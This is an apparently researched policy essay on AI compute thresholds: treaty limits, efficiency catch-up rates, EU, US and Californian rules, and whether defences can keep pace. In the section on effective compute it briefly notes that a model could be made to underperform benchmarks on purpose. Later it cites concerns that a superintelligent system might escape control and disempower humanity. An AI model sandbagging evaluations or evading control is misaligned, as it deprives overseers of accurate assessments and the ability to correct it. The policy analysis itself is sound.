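A limit on total inference would mostly affect popular models. A model that uses 40 billion parameters per token can write 12.5 trillion tokens with 10^24 FLOP. A service that wrote a trillion tokens a day would use that much compute in under two weeks, even if it only provided recipes and homework help. Limiting the inference spent on a single task would fit the purpose of the rule better, and operators of large data centres could enforce it. But users could split a task into parts, and the operator would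 have to examine their requests to see which ones belonged together. Small private clusters would have nobody to enforce the limit.

It seems better to allow for inference and post-training when choosing the training limit. Testers could give models trained within the limit the best available post-training and as much inference as a determined group could afford, then see what the models can do. If these methods together improved a model as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, the limit would have to start ten times lower than one based on tests of the plain model. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate of about that size for the move to reasoning models alone. This margin would need revising whenever someone found a better way to use existing models, and it would not affect models that are already public.

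## Must the limits fall at all?

A treaty meant to keep anyone from obtaining a particular capability has to lower its limit as the compute needed to reach that capability falls. But most existing rules on training compute have other aims, and some capabilities may become less dangerous as people learn to defend against them.

If society can safely tolerate somewhat more capable models each year, the limit should change by a factor of d/g a year. Here d is the factor by which developers would have to multiply training compute each year to achieve that gain in capability with unchanged methods, and g is the catch-up rate. The original argument assumes that d is 1, which means that tolerance never grows.

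| Yearly growth in what society can tolerate (d) | Limit if g is 3× | Limit if g is 10× | Limit if g is 60× |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (d = 1) | Falls 3× a year | Falls 10× a year | Falls 60× a year |
| 3× | Stays the same | Falls 3.3× a year | Falls 20× a year |
| 10× | Rises 3.3× a year | Stays the same | Falls 6× a year |

Nobody has measured d. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes a similar point without numbers, saying that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold may have to fall. That isn't quite right if society becomes more vulnerable, for example because more people want to misuse AI, since d would then be below 1.

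### Thresholds used as a filter

Heim and Koessler think regulators should use a compute threshold as a first filter. Developers above it would have to notify the government and test their models. The test results would help decide which safeguards the models need, because compute alone is too crude a measure of risk to decide that. If the threshold is too low, some developers do unnecessary tests, and if it is too high, some risky models go untested. A treaty limit has no such second stage, so setting it too low or too high does more harm.

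When a compute threshold is used as a filter, rising efficiency is a reason both to lower it and to raise it. Lowering it keeps it at the same level of capability. But cheaper training also brings more start-ups and academics under the rule, which raises costs for them and the regulator, and a higher threshold would avoid this. Heim and Koessler call this a possible dilemma. Cheaper hardware is a simpler case, because it changes who can afford a given number of operations but not what those operations produce. A regulator who raises the threshold because hardware is cheaper is accepting more risk to save effort.

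Heim and Koessler expect better knowledge to raise thresholds. Regulators cover today's models because those models might be dangerous, and they can stop covering models of a certain size if tests show that these are harmless. Changes in the number of malicious users, or in how well society copes with attacks, could move the threshold either way. They recommend a review at least every couple of months, far more often than the MIRI draft's conferences, which take place every three years.

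A regulator could also tie the threshold to the compute used to train the largest model so far, or to a tenth of that. Kumar and Manning forecast that the second rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the number above any fixed threshold keeps growing. A regulator could talk to that many developers. But the compute used in the largest runs has grown about 5× a year, so the threshold would rise 25-fold in two years. If training also became 3× more efficient each year, a model just under the threshold after those two years would be as capable as one trained with 225 times the original threshold using the original methods.

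Such a rule makes sense for governments that want to learn about new dangers, since the largest developers usually encounter those first. But it would not work as a ban on a fixed capability, because it would eventually permit everything it once prohibited.

### Adjusting for efficiency

Another idea is to count "effective compute", the number of operations in a run multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used. If a developer's methods are nine times as efficient as those of some base year, a run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 9 × 10^25. A threshold in these units can stay at the same number for years and still correspond to the same capability. It also accounts for differences between developers' methods, so a company couldn't use a secret improvement to stay under the threshold.

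Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now. Calculating how efficient a method is requires a measure of performance, and researchers don't agree on one. How well a model predicts text improves smoothly with compute but is a poor indicator of harm. Benchmarks are closer to what people worry about, but scores can jump suddenly, and a developer could make its model do badly on purpose. The result also depends on whether testers measure before or after post-training. Developers would have to reveal more about their methods, and nobody would know a model's effective compute reliably until the model existed. Heim and Koessler think the measure is better suited to companies, which can use it internally to decide when to run safety tests.

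The last problem is the worst one for a treaty that has to stop a model before anyone trains it. Inspectors could avoid it by using the same efficiency factor for everybody, based on last year's tests of permitted models. But dividing a fixed threshold by a factor that grows each year lowers the limit each year, so an efficiency-adjusted threshold is a way of carrying out the reductions. The enforcement burden grows just as it would if the treaty lowered the limit directly.

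The 2023 American executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. To stay at the same level of capability three years later, the threshold would have had to fall to 3.7 × 10^24 if training efficiency grew 3× a year, or to 10^23 if it grew 10× a year. At least 324 models were already above 10^23 by mid-2025, and a government that wants reports on the newest models has little use for reports on most of those.

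### What lawmakers have done

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a threshold that follows the frontier. Under *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Developers of such models must assess and reduce large-scale risks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must amend the threshold when necessary so that it reflects "the state of the art".

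The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* says that updates are meant to keep singling out the most advanced models. It also says that the group of models covered may change with "potential societal adaptation to increasingly advanced models". So the law allows for d being above 1, though it contains no method for measuring d.

The threshold was still 10^25 in September 2026, and many more models have crossed it. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported exceeding it, and estimated there might be several others. A year later, Epoch AI counted 33 worldwide. Political pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted it higher to ease the burden on local companies, and that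 experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising it. Industry lobbyists in Germany have asked for 10^26.

The Commission has been slow to decide whether to change the threshold. An internal note listed a review of it among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), although he expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months. The amendments that took effect in July left the duties on general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to fine developers who breach those duties, according to Legal 500's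 *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

An outdated threshold does limited harm in the EU because officials can correct individual cases. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The only similar safeguard in the MIRI draft is that inspectors can refuse runs at monitored sites.

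The American order set its threshold above every model known at the time. It required the Secretary of Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly, but the threshold was still 10^26 when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York has since aligned its RAISE Act closely with the Californian law.

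A revenue test solves the problem of small developers, because a university that can now afford a large run still has little revenue. But the test would be useless in a treaty like the one MIRI proposes, because a hidden project may have no revenue, and even a legitimate company can train a very capable model before it earns much.

None of these governments appears to have lowered a threshold for general-purpose models because training became more efficient. This shows that a law can work with a fixed or rising threshold, but it is weak evidence about treaties, since none of these laws tries to keep a fixed capability from everyone. They all cover only the most advanced models, which assumes that the capabilities of last year's leading models are acceptable once enough developers have surpassed them.

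### Can defences catch up?

Pilz and colleagues give the main reason to think last year's frontier might be acceptable. Developers with the most compute usually discover a dangerous capability first, and others reach it later. In between, the leaders can warn governments and use their stronger models for defence, for example to find flaws in software before others can exploit them with weaker models. This works only if the leaders look for dangers and share what they find, so Pilz and colleagues want governments to require risk assessments and set up ways to share the results.

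Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, argued in 2025 that governments should concentrate on using this interval, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". She thinks trying to stop capabilities from spreading is mostly the wrong response to misuse, because the cost of reproducing them falls so quickly. Bernardi and colleagues made a related case in 2024 for societal adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has spread to a given extent. Societies can do this by preventing harmful uses, defending against them or repairing the damage. For attacks on a power grid, that might mean better security software and spare transformers.

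How long defenders keep their lead depends on how the capability spreads. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million. Efficiency gains alone would cut that to $1 million in about four years at 3× a year, or two years at 10× a year. But the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to eight months, so defenders usually lose their lead when somebody releases the weights of a comparable model, long before training becomes cheap. Delaying such releases would therefore give defenders more time than lowering a training limit would.

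In 2026 Anthropic tried to use the interval by restricting its Claude Mythos model, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to vetted partners. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* reports that Anthropic wanted to reduce misuse and give security systems time to adapt.

For hacking, the interval is now about six to seven months. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox used flaws that defenders had already found and fixed, but the defenders hadn't yet delivered the fixes to users, and the attacker could learn from the fixes. Browsers update themselves, unlike a lot of industrial and hospital equipment, which owners may not patch for years. Six months is probably enough time to repair a well-maintained browser, but much too short for everything else connected to the internet.

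There is less evidence from biology. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI design tools could rewrite dangerous proteins so that the software that screens orders for DNA manufacturers often missed them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The team worked only on computers and never made the proteins. The defenders found a gap and mostly closed it, but an attacker may need only one order to get through, and not every manufacturer screens orders.

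Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker even when the defender has better models. They want governments to act early to restrict the spread of capabilities like that. Limits on training compute may be a poor way to do this, though. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that specialised biological tools take about a hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models, and data quality matters more for them. A limit low enough to stop these tools would cover very many developers.

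Under a treaty, leading developers who obeyed the limit would lose their lead in training, but they would keep most of the world's chips and could run far more copies of a model than a hidden group could. Defenders could use those copies to check software for vulnerabilities and repair them for as long as the treaty kept capability from advancing. The limit would then have to fall only until the repairs were finished. If they took three years and the danger was already close, the limit would still need to fall 27-fold with training efficiency growing 3× a year, or 1,000-fold with it growing 10× a year.

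### The drafters' reply

Scher and colleagues support defensive work but think it won't be enough. They accept that securing all critical computer systems may eventually be possible, but they expect a period before then when AI can attack the systems that remain unsecured. They also expect some attacks, possibly including biological weapons, to be cheap to carry out and infeasible to defend against. Superintelligence might add new kinds of technology, such as advanced nanotechnology or new methods of psychological manipulation. They consider it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be catastrophically dangerous and too hard to defend against.

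That conclusion depends on how many such technologies there are. If AI produced ten new means of attack, each with an independent 10% chance of being impossible to defend against, the chance that at least one had no defense would be 65%. With a 2% chance each, it would be 18%. The outcome is "overwhelmingly likely" only if there are many new technologies or the chance for each is high. This is more plausible for a superintelligence, which might invent many technologies, than for a model slightly better than today's.

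Their other argument is that any actor who builds superintelligence anywhere threatens everyone, because the system itself might escape control and be able to disempower humanity. This argument holds whatever the balance between attack and defence in any particular field, and no amount of software repair makes the threat tolerable. Even a reliable method for making such systems safe wouldn't fully remove the danger, since a careless developer could ignore it. For this threat, d seems unlikely to rise above 1 until governments have both such a method and some way to make everyone use it.

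The conditions the drafters suggest for lifting the restrictions include a research field with years of success at solving such problems, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a single globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Until something like that exists, the limit has to keep falling as training requires less compute.

Whether the limit must keep falling depends heavily on the type of danger. For cyberattacks, it is reasonable to hope that the limit will stop falling after some years of repairs. That hope is weaker for biological weapons and has little basis for an uncontrollable system.

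### Slowing the frontier without stopping it

Some people want AI to advance more slowly but not to stop. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants third-party evaluators and an antitrust exemption that would let companies coordinate on safety.

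A limit on training compute could slow frontier AI progress even if it were never lowered. Suppose the compute used in the largest runs grows 5× a year and better methods add another 3×, so that effective compute grows 15× a year. If governments froze training compute at its present maximum, effective compute would grow only 3× a year, which is about 40% of the old rate on a logarithmic scale. If methods instead improved 10× a year, the freeze would cut growth from 50× to 10× a year, or about 60% of the old rate.

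To halve the speed exactly, governments could raise the limit by about 30% a year in the first case. In the second, they would have to lower it by about 30% a year, far less than the tenfold cut needed to keep capability constant. These figures assume that the catch-up rate also applies at the frontier, and that methods keep improving as fast when training runs stop growing. Methods would probably improve somewhat more slowly, which would make a fixed limit more likely to be enough.

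### Treaties that last a few years

If a treaty has an end date, its drafters can set the limit once, at the level they expect to need on the last day. For a two-year treaty, that is one-ninth of the present compute requirement if the requirement falls 3× a year, or one-hundredth if it falls 10×. The limit is stricter than necessary at first, but it needs no later reduction that a party could veto. For a five-year treaty, the limit would have to be 1/243 or 1/100,000 of the present requirement, so setting it once is practical only if training efficiency improves slowly.

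The cluster cap is easier, because a secret run only has to be slow enough that it can't finish before the treaty ends, even if the hidden group waits for better methods before starting. If the run would take D years with today's methods, the earliest it can finish is

(1 + ln(D × ln g)) / ln g

years from now, provided that waiting helps at all. The table applies this to MIRI's cap of 16 H100s with a compute requirement of 10^24 FLOP, and to a much looser cap of 1,000 H100s with a requirement of 10^27. Both assume that the chips run at full speed and that new methods reach the group as soon as anyone finds them.

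| Catch-up rate | 16 H100s, requirement of 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 H100s, requirement of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 20 months | 4.2 years |
| 10× a year | 13 months | 2.3 years |
| 60× a year | 9 months | 17 months |

A treaty that lasts less than these times doesn't need to lower its cluster cap. If the dangerous capability still takes 10^27 FLOP, a two-year halt could allow clusters of up to 1,000 chips at the low and middle rates. Inspectors would mostly deal with sites they can find within days of the start, and police wouldn't need informants and stings to find servers in offices.

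If the requirement is already near 10^24 FLOP, a short treaty is much harder to enforce because the cap has to be low from the start. On the drafters' timetable, inspectors would finish finding the smallest clusters just as a two-year treaty ended.

Capability might also jump after a short halt. If research continued during a two-year treaty and methods became 10 times more efficient each year, developers could afterwards combine methods 100 times more efficient with all the chips built in the meantime. The halt would then have been worthwhile only if people had used the time to prepare. Two years might be enough to secure the most important software, but it is less likely to be enough to improve defences against engineered diseases, because those defences need factories and trained staff as well as research.

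How long limits are needed to guard against uncontrollable AI depends on how long the safety research takes, and nobody knows how hard the problem is. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, but might not be enough. They also expect governments to want at least some years to deal with other problems, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

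Some people think a short pause would suffice because AI systems could do the safety research themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have had teams working towards this, though OpenAI has disbanded its team. Scher and colleagues call relying on AI systems to do this research an irresponsible gamble. The early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem, and more capable ones are more dangerous to build. The researchers would also need to know that the systems were trying to help, or be able to get useful work out of them even if they weren't.

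Scher and colleagues prefer an agreement that can last for decades, because governments can end it early if the problem turns out to be easy. A short treaty would need renewing if the problem turned out to be hard, and any government that regretted the treaty could refuse. But the drafters of a longer agreement have to plan for limits that keep falling, even though they may never need most of the reductions.
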